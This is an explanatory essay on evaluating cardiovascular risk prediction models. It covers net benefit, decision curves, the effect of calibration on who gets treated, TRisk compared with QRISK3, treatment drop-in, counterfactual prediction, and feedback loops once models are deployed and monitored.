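Lowering the treatment threshold for women from 10% to 5% identifies more of those who will have a heart attack or stroke, but more women then take a statin they would never have needed. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many needless prescriptions are acceptable for each extra case identified. Every treatment threshold implies a figure for this.

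### The exchange rate behind a threshold

Suppose treatment brings a benefit *B* to a person who would otherwise have the event. To a person who would not, it does harm *H*, such as side effects and years of tablets. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected gain from treatment is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. The threshold *t* is the risk at which this gain is zero, so

$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 10% accepts nine false positives for each true positive, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains. At a threshold of 5% the doctor accepts 19, and at 20%, four.

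*B* is less than the full value of avoiding a heart attack, because treatment often fails to prevent one. If statins prevent a quarter of events, giving them for ten years to 40 people at exactly 10% risk would reduce the expected number of events from four to three.

To score a model on a group of *N* people, count *B* as 1. Each true positive (TP) then adds 1 and each false positive (FP) subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives the net benefit:

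$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{TP}}{N} - \frac{\text{FP}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The net benefit formula needs no separate term for missed cases, because each one already lowers the count of true positives. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) reports a maximum net benefit of about 0.020 for two models on the Framingham dataset. This is equivalent to finding 20 future cases in every 1,000 people without treating anyone unnecessarily.

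A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a model's net benefit over a range of risk thresholds, alongside the net benefits of treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has a positive net benefit only if the event rate is above the threshold. The model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both of the others.

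Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, rearranges the formula so that doctors can check it against familiar numbers:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{s}{1-t}\,\left(\text{PPV} - t\right)$$

Here *s* is the share of people the model flags and PPV is the positive predictive value. Treating only the people the model flags is better than treating nobody only if the PPV is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody only if the event rate among unflagged people is below the threshold.

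Hoessly also warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the treatment's real harms and benefits. These can differ between patients. A healthy 50-year-old might accept a one-in-twenty chance of benefit from a daily tablet, while an 80-year-old who already takes ten drugs might not. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) argues that a decision curve for the whole population can mislead when subgroups value outcomes differently.

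### Same ranking, different prescriptions

Net benefit depends on both ranking and calibration, though calibration matters most near the treatment threshold. In this invented example, three models forecast the risk of 1,000 people, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is 10% or higher.

| People | True risk | Calibrated model | Model that is too high | Model that is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
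| 600 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 200 | 8% | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| 150 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| 50 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Treated** | | 200 | 400 | 50 |
| **Events among those treated** | | 33 | 49 | 15 |
| **Net benefit** | | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

All three models rank people in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. But the second and third models each misstate one group's risk by three percentage points, which doubles the number of people treated under the second and cuts it by three quarters under the third. The 200 extra people treated under the second model include 16 future cases. If treating one future case justifies nine needless treatments, 16 cases justify 144, but 184 of these people are treated needlessly.

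A much larger error far from the threshold would not change who is treated. If a model forecast 60% for the 50 people whose true risk is 30%, its expected calibration error would be 0.015, compared with 0.006 for the model that is too high, but doctors would treat the same people as with the calibrated model. A developer who chose between these two by expected calibration error would pick the model that is too high, even though it leads to worse treatment decisions.

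Worse errors can make using a model more harmful than using none. Overestimating risk leads to treating people whose true risk is below the threshold, and Hoessly shows that this can push net benefit below zero, most easily when the threshold is above the event rate. Underestimating risk can make a model worse than treating everyone, most easily when the threshold is below the event rate.

### TRisk and QRISK3 per 1,000 people

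Rao and colleagues applied decision curves to the cardiovascular version of TRisk, the survival model based on BEHRT, in a June 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The study covered 2.97 million adults in CPRD aged 25 to 84 with no cardiovascular disease or statin prescription at the start. The researchers trained TRisk on patients from 291 English practices and tested it on 747,076 patients from 98 others. They picked each patient's index date at random and gave the model all earlier diagnoses, medications, tests and procedures. TRisk predicted the same outcome as QRISK3, also over ten years. Because TRisk is a survival model, they could keep patients who left early, whom the 2022 comparison of BEHRT and QRISK3 had excluded.

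TRisk had a C-index of 0.910, compared with 0.831 for QRISK3. DeepSurv, a neural network that uses only QRISK3's predictors, scored 0.846, so a more flexible formula accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The rest presumably comes from TRisk's much larger input. TRisk's lead grew when the researchers narrowed the age range, so better use of age doesn't explain that lead.

Rao and colleagues also counted how many people each model would flag per 1,000 and how many of those flagged had an event. The table uses the counts from their preprint, which agree with the percentages in the journal version. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

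| Threshold | Model | Flagged | Events among those flagged | Share with an event | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | QRISK3 | 272 | 36 | 13.2% | 0.010 |
| 10% | TRisk | 216 | 39 | 18.1% | 0.019 |
| 15% | QRISK3 | 187 | 29 | 15.5% | 0.001 |
| 15% | TRisk | 178 | 37 | 20.8% | 0.012 |
| 20% | QRISK3 | 131 | 24 | 18.3% | −0.003 |
| 20% | TRisk | 152 | 35 | 23.0% | 0.006 |

At the 15% threshold, TRisk has 141 false positives and QRISK3 has 158, so the calculation is

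$$\text{TRisk: } \frac{37}{1000} - \frac{141}{1000}\cdot\frac{0.15}{0.85} = 0.012, \qquad \text{QRISK3: } \frac{29}{1000} - \frac{158}{1000}\cdot\frac{0.15}{0.85} = 0.001$$

The difference of 0.011 is equivalent to 11 more true positives per 1,000 people with no more false positives. Eight of the 11 are extra cases, and the 17 fewer false positives are equivalent to the other three. QRISK3's figure is so small that rounding matters, since half an event either way would change it by 0.0006.

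TRisk's forecasts are also more spread out than QRISK3's, with more people at very low and very high risk. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% therefore removes only 30% of the people TRisk flags, but more than half of those QRISK3 flags.

For a long time, the standard policy for people with diabetes was to treat everyone. Rao and colleagues retrained TRisk on patients with diabetes and tested it on 14,518 others, of whom 11.7% had an event. At a 10% threshold, TRisk would leave 243 of every 1,000 patients untreated, and two of those 243 had an event. That rate of 0.8% is far below the threshold, so by Hoessly's rule TRisk is clearly better than treating everyone. The counts give a net benefit of 0.044 for TRisk, 0.030 for QRISK3 and 0.019 for treating everyone. NICE has since moved to using QRISK3 for people with type 2 diabetes, so the smaller gap between TRisk and QRISK3 is now more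 relevant than the gap between TRisk and treating everyone.

### Could a third fewer people take statins?

Rao and colleagues conclude that TRisk could reduce the number of people eligible for treatment by about a third while preventing at least as many events. With a 15% threshold, TRisk would make 178 people eligible, with 37 events among them, compared with 272 people and 36 events for QRISK3 at the recommended 10%. They cite trials in which statins and blood pressure drugs reduced risk by a similar proportion in most kinds of patient. If statins prevent a quarter of events in both groups, each policy prevents about nine events, but 19 people are treated per event prevented with TRisk, compared with 30 with QRISK3.

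Only part of the 34.6% reduction comes from the model. At the same 10% threshold, TRisk flags 20.6% fewer people than QRISK3 and catches three more events. Reaching 34.6% also requires raising the threshold, so that people with a forecast of 10 to 15% are no longer offered treatment. If a 12% risk was worth treating before, it is still worth treating when a better model makes the forecast. Rao and colleagues agree that their results are no reason to withhold treatment from people at lower risk. They write that where drugs are cheap and safe, a health service could treat a larger share of the population and still use TRisk to choose whom to treat.

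More seriously, the counts cover much less than ten years. Half the patients had under 2.5 years of follow-up, and a quarter had under ten months. The researchers allowed for censoring in the decision curves, but in the counts they treated patients who left early as non-cases. The quartiles suggest that follow-up averaged about three and a half years. An event rate of 4.5% over that time is about 1.3% a year, or roughly 12% over ten years if the rate stays constant. On that estimate, the table omits more than half of the events that matter for a ten-year forecast.

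This probably explains why QRISK3 seems to do worse at the 20% threshold than treating nobody, since many of the people it flagged hadn't yet had time to fall ill. TRisk is also ahead on the decision curves at every relevant threshold, so its lead does not depend on the counts alone. But the claim that treating a third fewer people prevents no fewer events does depend on the counts, and later events could change the result. For example, another 75 people per 1,000 might have an event by year ten. If the 272 people flagged by QRISK3 included 50 of them and the 178 flagged by TRisk included 42, the totals would become 86 and 79, and TRisk's smaller group would no longer include as many events. TRisk's advantage might well be greatest in the early years, because its input includes the tests and prescriptions that follow a doctor's first suspicion. Separate results for each year of follow-up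 would show whether the lead lasts.

QRISK3 was also at a disadvantage because many of its inputs were missing. Total cholesterol was missing for 73% of patients, body mass index for 59%, smoking status for 48% and systolic blood pressure for 39%, and the researchers filled in these values statistically. A GP who calculates QRISK3 during an appointment can measure or ask about all four. The study therefore compares how well the two models use existing records, and TRisk's lead over a full QRISK3 assessment could be smaller. But Rao and colleagues point out that QRISK3's C-index was broadly in line with the range of about 0.84 to 0.88 found in earlier studies.

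People with no entries before the index date were left out of the test, on the grounds that a forecast without any input has little clinical value. That makes sense for testing a transformer, but a health service still has to decide what to do about them, and QRISK3 can at least use their age and sex.

The 98 test practices contributed to the same database as the other 291, in the same years up to 2015. Rao and colleagues defend this by arguing that CPRD represents the UK population well, that developers of established scores such as QRISK3 also validated them on a single British database, and that TRisk should be easier to move to other systems because it uses standard code dictionaries. But they also call for tests in other British and foreign data. Those tests could reduce TRisk's lead, because BEHRT lost more accuracy than simpler models in regions it had not been trained on. The researchers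 also acknowledge that some patients start statins soon after the index date, which can distort the forecasts.

Replacing QRISK3 with TRisk would change who gets treated as well as how many. QRISK3 and DeepSurv ranked people in much the same order, but TRisk's forecasts for individuals correlated poorly with QRISK3's. The net reduction of 94 people per 1,000 may therefore consist of more than 94 who lose the offer of a statin, partly offset by others who gain one.

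The study gives good reason to think that TRisk could find as many early events as QRISK3 in practices like these, from the same records and with fewer prescriptions. The reduction of about a fifth at the current threshold is the fairer estimate of what the model itself contributes. Neither figure is backed by a full ten years of outcomes.

### Forecasts in place of routine checks

The measurements QRISK3 uses are often missing because many people never have them taken. The NHS Health Check, introduced in 2009, checks people aged 40 to 74 for cardiovascular risk factors. According to *Accurate machine learning-based CVD risk prediction in primary care* (January 2026), only about 60% of eligible people were invited over a five-year period, and half of those attended. About 70% of eligible people therefore went without a check.

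The paper proposes forecasting risk from whatever information is available. The researchers trained 4,096 small models, none of them transformers, on different combinations of 14 predictors, so that a doctor can use one that matches the data they have. They tested the models in five British and Dutch studies with 105,550 participants.

| Model | Middle half of C-statistics |
|---|---|
| All partial models | 0.71–0.73 |
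| Partial models with two to four predictors | 0.70–0.71 |
| SCORE2, the European score | 0.71–0.75 |
| Pooled cohort equations, the older American score | 0.70–0.74 |

The developers could test QRISK3 in only one of the studies, where it scored 0.72. Models without blood pressure and cholesterol did about as well as models that included them, so measuring them at a check seems to add little to the ranking once a few other facts are known. Calibration was reasonable in most of the studies, but the models somewhat underestimated risk in two. Near a 10% threshold, even a small underestimate could result in people not being offered treatment, as in the invented example.

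A health check also provides measurements that doctors need for diagnosis, which a forecast cannot do. *Reply to: What evidence is required to justify the NHS Health Check programme?* (2025) describes an observational study in UK Biobank in which people who attended a check had more early diagnoses of high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and chronic kidney disease than similar people who did not. A model may rank people well without their blood pressure, but somebody still has to measure it before a doctor can diagnose and treat hypertension.

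Forecasts from records could instead help practices decide whom to invite first. Rao and colleagues suggest running TRisk across a practice's patients and alerting GPs to those who may need attention. Their counts allow a rough estimate of the gain, assuming half of those invited attend, regardless of risk. Inviting 600 of every 1,000 people at random would lead to 300 checks and reach about 13 of the 45 people who later had an event. Inviting only the 152 with a TRisk score of 20% or higher would lead to 76 checks and reach about 17. Using QRISK3 with the same incomplete records would reach 12 with 66 checks, so a practice could get much of this reduction in checks without a transformer. With either model, the practice would need another way to reach people with hardly any records.

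## How treatment and clinical use change the forecast

A GP deciding whether to offer a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it. A model trained on health records instead forecasts the risk under the care that similar patients went on to receive, which for some of them included a statin.

### Statins that start after the index date

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and nobody in either group takes a statin on the index date. Doctors recognise that group A is at higher risk and soon start 800 of its members on a statin, but they start nobody in group B. The statin prevents a quarter of the cardiovascular events that those 800 people would otherwise have had.

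| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in ten years if nobody took a statin | 120 | 100 |
| People who start a statin | 800 | 0 |
| Events prevented | 24 | 0 |
| Events in the records | 96 | 100 |

A model trained on these records would forecast 9.6% for group A and 10% for group B. Both forecasts are calibrated because they match what happened. But a GP who used a 10% threshold would offer statins to group B and not to group A, whose members have more to gain. Without statins, group A's risk would go back up to 12%.

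Statisticians call it treatment drop-in when people start a treatment during follow-up that lowers the risk being measured. Xu, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, followed 1,046,736 people in CPRD who had never taken a statin, and about 20% started one during follow-up. If those who started had an average risk and statins cut it by a quarter, the overall event rate would fall by no more than 5%. The resulting forecast error will be larger for the kinds of patient doctors treat most often.

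TRisk has this problem too, because Rao and colleagues kept following people who started a statin after the index date. A transformer may also learn the treatment pattern more thoroughly than a risk score with few inputs does, because a recent cholesterol test or a run of appointments can indicate who is about to get a prescription.

### Forecasting risk under a stated treatment

The forecast a GP needs depends on a treatment plan as well as a record. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) defines it as

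$$R^{a}(\tau \mid X) = P\left(T^{a} < \tau \mid X\right)$$

Here *X* is what the doctor knows on the index date, *a* is a plan such as "never start a statin" or "start now and continue", and *T*<sup>a</sup> is the time at which the event would happen under that plan. Each patient follows only one plan, so the records never show what would have happened to that patient under a different one.

*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2017) explains that ending each patient's follow-up on the day they start a statin corrects the forecast only if the decision to start depends on nothing that has changed since the index date. In practice, doctors often prescribe statins because a patient's blood pressure or cholesterol has got worse. The patients who remain untreated are then healthier than average, so the forecast is still too low.

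Weighting can correct for this. Suppose 100 people have the same worsening cholesterol, and 80 of them start a statin. Each of the 20 who don't start one counts five times, to stand in for the others as well. In general, an untreated patient gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(\text{untreated} \mid X)}$$

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out three conditions for estimating patients' risk without treatment. The treatment must be well defined. The data must include everything that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome. And every kind of patient must have some chance of staying untreated, because if doctors treat everybody with very high cholesterol, there are no records of how such patients fare without treatment.

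The method was tested on 4,149 Americans who had never taken a statin, 288 of whom had a cardiovascular event. An ordinary model generally underestimated the risk these people would have faced without statins, and a weighted model was better calibrated.

Testing models against recorded outcomes can also make the wrong model look better. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, about half the patients started treatment, and the goal was to predict what would happen if nobody did. The ordinary model had a smaller average squared error than the weighted one when compared with the recorded outcomes (2.9 against 5.5), but a larger error when compared with the outcomes without treatment, which are known in a simulation (3.6 against 1.0). The same reversal appeared in the American data, but the differences there could be due to chance.

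### Borrowing treatment effects from trials

Developers can estimate the effect of treatment from patient records, or they can take it from randomised trials and build it into the model. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) identifies these as the two main approaches.

Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the records of four million people in CPRD Aurum to develop versions of the second approach in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. None of their models is a transformer. The table shows the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with and without blood pressure drugs, for their hypothetical patient, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

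| Model | With drugs | Without drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Drug effect fixed at its value from trials | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| The same model three months later, after drugs lower her pressure to 120 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Drug effect fixed, with her pressure from before treatment as the input | 13.0% | 17.5% |

In the ordinary model, the drugs seem to raise her risk, probably because people who take them tend to have had worse blood pressure for longer. Fixing the drug effect at the value measured in trials makes her forecast risk lower with the drugs than without them. But at her next appointment, the model counts the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they produced. Using her blood pressure from before treatment avoids the double counting.

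Another version starts from an ordinary forecast at the first visit, 16.9% for this woman, and adjusts it for later changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. Lowering her systolic pressure to 120 would reduce the risk to 10.7%, taking a statin to 12.6%, and reaching healthy levels on all three measures to 6.2%. A GP could use these numbers to compare treatments, which a single risk score doesn't allow.

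Risk forecasts under a given treatment plan are hard to check. The model was well calibrated in the main test, but Sperrin and colleagues had estimated what would have happened to each patient under the plan using the same treatment effects from trials as the model, so the test could not show whether those effects were correct. When they used weighting instead, the model appeared miscalibrated. But a small fraction of patients carried most of the weight, and the estimated treatment effects were in the wrong direction, probably because the records don't include all of the doctors' reasons for prescribing.

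Ordinary models sometimes get treatment effects right. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand general practice, found that their estimates often agreed with those from causal methods. But a developer can check a model's estimates only by comparing them with evidence from outside the model, such as a trial.

Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to deep learning. In the Oxford thesis *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Li (2022), one of BEHRT's developers, presents a framework for forecasting outcomes under hypothetical treatments and tries it in two case studies.

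### What an explanation of a forecast can show

A doctor may also want to know why a forecast is high. Rao, Li and colleagues (2021) used a version of BEHRT to study this question in *An explainable Transformer-based deep learning model for the prediction of incident heart failure*. Their data covered 100,071 patients in CPRD, 13,050 of whom developed heart failure.

One study of heart failure prediction used a perturbation method, which adds random noise to the embedding of each entry in a record and measures how much noise it takes to change the forecast. The less noise it takes, the more important the entry is. For each disease or drug, the study then divided its average importance in patients who developed heart failure by its average importance in those who didn't. A ratio above 1 links the entry with heart failure, and a ratio below 1 links it with staying free of it. The ratio compares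 how much the model relies on an entry in the two groups, so a value of 1.5 does not mean that the patient's risk is 50% higher.

Most established risk factors, including diabetes and earlier heart attacks, had ratios above 1. But in patients aged 70 to 80, high blood pressure had a ratio below 1, which made it look protective. About three quarters of the patients with high blood pressure were taking drugs for it, and these drugs had some of the lowest ratios. The apparent protection disappeared among untreated patients, whose ratios were 1.06 at ages 70 to 75 and 0.98 at 75 to 80, with both confidence intervals including 1.

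Treatment could plausibly explain the odd result, although patients whose doctors chose not to treat them may also have had milder disease. Either way, a GP who took the result at face value could conclude that high blood pressure is harmless in old age.

The method is more useful for finding out what the model has learned. Cough medicines and bronchodilators, which open the airways, were strongly linked to later heart failure. Rao and colleagues suggest that doctors may have mistaken early heart failure for lung disease, since both cause breathlessness. If so, the model is partly detecting an illness the patient already has.

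The analysis covered only the fifths of patients with the lowest and highest predicted risk. The researchers chose these groups because the model ranked patients best within them, and to avoid patients whose outcomes it had predicted wrongly. So the findings may not apply to people in the middle of the range, for whom treatment decisions are often hardest, and they can't explain the model's mistakes.

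The researchers also suggest that digoxin, a heart drug, might help prevent heart failure, because its ratio stayed below 1 in every period they examined. This is weak evidence, since a lasting difference between patients who receive digoxin and those who don't could produce the same pattern. The researchers urge great caution about causal claims and present the findings as hypotheses for further study.

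### Deleting a drug from the record

Deleting a drug from a patient's record and running the model again produces a forecast for a patient who was never prescribed the drug but whose record is otherwise identical. It does not show what would happen if this patient stopped taking the drug. For Joan, deleting the blood pressure drug would leave a record of high blood pressure that her doctor never treated, perhaps because it was mild.

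Pande and colleagues used this kind of editing to estimate drug effects with their dialysis model. For each drug, they compared the average forecast when the drug's token was inserted into patients' records with the average when it was removed. Adding lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that also protects the kidneys, lowered the predicted risk by 0.2 percentage points. Adding loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid, raised it by 0.7 points.

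The second result is large, given that only 1.1% of patients had the outcome, but it doesn't show that loop diuretics cause it. Doctors give these drugs to patients whose kidneys are already failing to clear fluid, so the prescription is a marker of severe disease, a problem known as confounding by indication. The researchers mention this and describe their estimates as exploratory. The model's outputs were also poorly calibrated, so differences between them can't be read as changes in risk.

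Simulated futures have the same weakness. A developer could add a statin to Joan's record, generate 1,000 futures and count the heart attacks. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between such simulations may reflect which patients doctors chose to treat rather than what the treatment did. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model that simulates how a COVID-19 admission might have gone if a few facts about the patient had been different. Its developers chose not to simulate different treatments because they considered the methodological problems unsolved.

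### When the forecast changes the outcome

When doctors act on forecasts, outcomes change. Suppose an accurate model forecasts a 12% risk for 1,000 people and a 4% risk for 9,000 others. Before doctors use the forecasts, 120 people in the first group and 360 in the second have an event. Doctors then give a statin to everyone with a forecast above 10%, which prevents a quarter of the events in the first group.

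| | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 1,000 with a 12% forecast | 120 | 90 |
| Events among the 9,000 with a 4% forecast | 360 | 360 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The model now seems to overestimate risk, because only 9% of the people given a 12% forecast had an event. It also ranks patients less accurately. Both changes happened because the model helped prevent 30 events. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of hospital readmission models, whose forecasts turn out wrong when staff act on them and prevent readmissions.

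The opposite can happen when doctors withdraw or withhold treatment because of a poor forecast. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die and staff withdraw life support as a result, the death will seem to confirm the forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If a model puts people who have had a stem-cell transplant below 10%, they no longer get ECMO and more of them die. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers it to them.

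Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival based on how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the better forecast, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

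| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive at six months when everyone is treated | 60 | 40 |
| Alive at six months when the model decides | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and withholding treatment has widened the gap between them and the other patients.

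The formal result covers a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if some group then does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. They also show how to interpret a change in AUROC:

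| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

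The first row shows the statin example and the last row shows the radiotherapy example. The table omits the model's accuracy before launch because that accuracy does not determine whether using the model helps or harms patients. In simulations where the treatment helped on average, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

Calibration can't show whether a model has helped patients either. The paper proves that a model calibrated before launch stays calibrated only if each kind of patient gets the same treatment as before, or if the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved anyone's outcome in this setting. Losing calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was good. In both examples the forecasts became wrong, in one because patients avoided heart attacks and strokes,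 and in the other because patients died.

In practice, English doctors already give statins to some people and not others, so none of the four rows describes the effect of replacing QRISK3 with TRisk. The researchers leave such cases to future work. The proof still shows that a hospital cannot judge a model by its AUROC alone.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after launch is better but can still mislead, because other things change at the same time. Cardiovascular risk in England was falling when Pate and colleagues studied it, so a practice that introduced a useless model in those years could have credited it with the improvement. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

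### What hospitals have tried

The main studies of BEHRT, Hi-BEHRT, TRisk and Delphi-2M test forecasts against past records. No doctor used the forecasts to treat the patients in those records, so the studies provide no direct evidence that using these models improves patients' health.

Epic is well placed to put such models in front of doctors because it also supplies their record software. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) presents Comet, which came before Curiosity-0826-4B, and acknowledges that its evaluation lacked the detailed disease definitions and validation found in some earlier studies of the same database. Chaffee reported in *Epic Systems wants to use AI to predict future health* (August 2026) that the company wants to forecast patients' health from millions of records. Neither source shows that patients do better when their doctors have these forecasts.

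Epic's older sepsis model, which was not a transformer, shows why such evidence matters. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that a low AUROC in a hospital can mean either that the model works badly there or that staff acted on its warnings in time.

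A simpler score may have helped patients when a hospital group used it to trigger a clear response. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a study of Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns that a hospital patient is getting worse. The New Jersey group RWJBarnabas Health used the index to alert emergency teams automatically, and the study found that mortality fell by 18%. That result reflects the combined effect of the score and the faster response. It also comes from patients who need help immediately, so it is weak evidence about five-year forecasts in general practice.

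Researchers trained Foresight, a generative transformer, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, using a secure NHS England system set up for COVID-19 research. NHS England paused the work in 2025 after the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them about using GP data in this way. Foresight was a research project and did not supply forecasts to doctors. The dispute shows that developers need clear permission for each use of the data, which will also matter when they want to retrain or monitor a model.

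### Monitoring and permitted updates

Rules for medical software already require some monitoring after launch. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a model, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. American law exempts some decision-support software from device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which may be difficult when a forecast draws on thousands of codes.

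The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence on devices in use. The AI Act of 2024 adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Great Britain tightened its monitoring rules for device manufacturers in June 2025.

What manufacturers monitor matters as much as whether they monitor at all. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors examined FDA principles from 2021 and 2023 and a European Medicines Agency paper, and found that the monitoring described in these documents focuses mostly on predictive performance. They argue that tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes may sometimes be necessary too.

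Without that information, even a routine update can do harm. In the statin example, 9% of the people with a 12% forecast had an event after treatment. A manufacturer who saw only the predictions and outcomes would conclude that the model was overestimating risk and recalibrate it to forecast 9% for such patients. New patients like these would then fall below the 10% threshold, so their doctors would not offer them a statin, and 12% of them would have an event.
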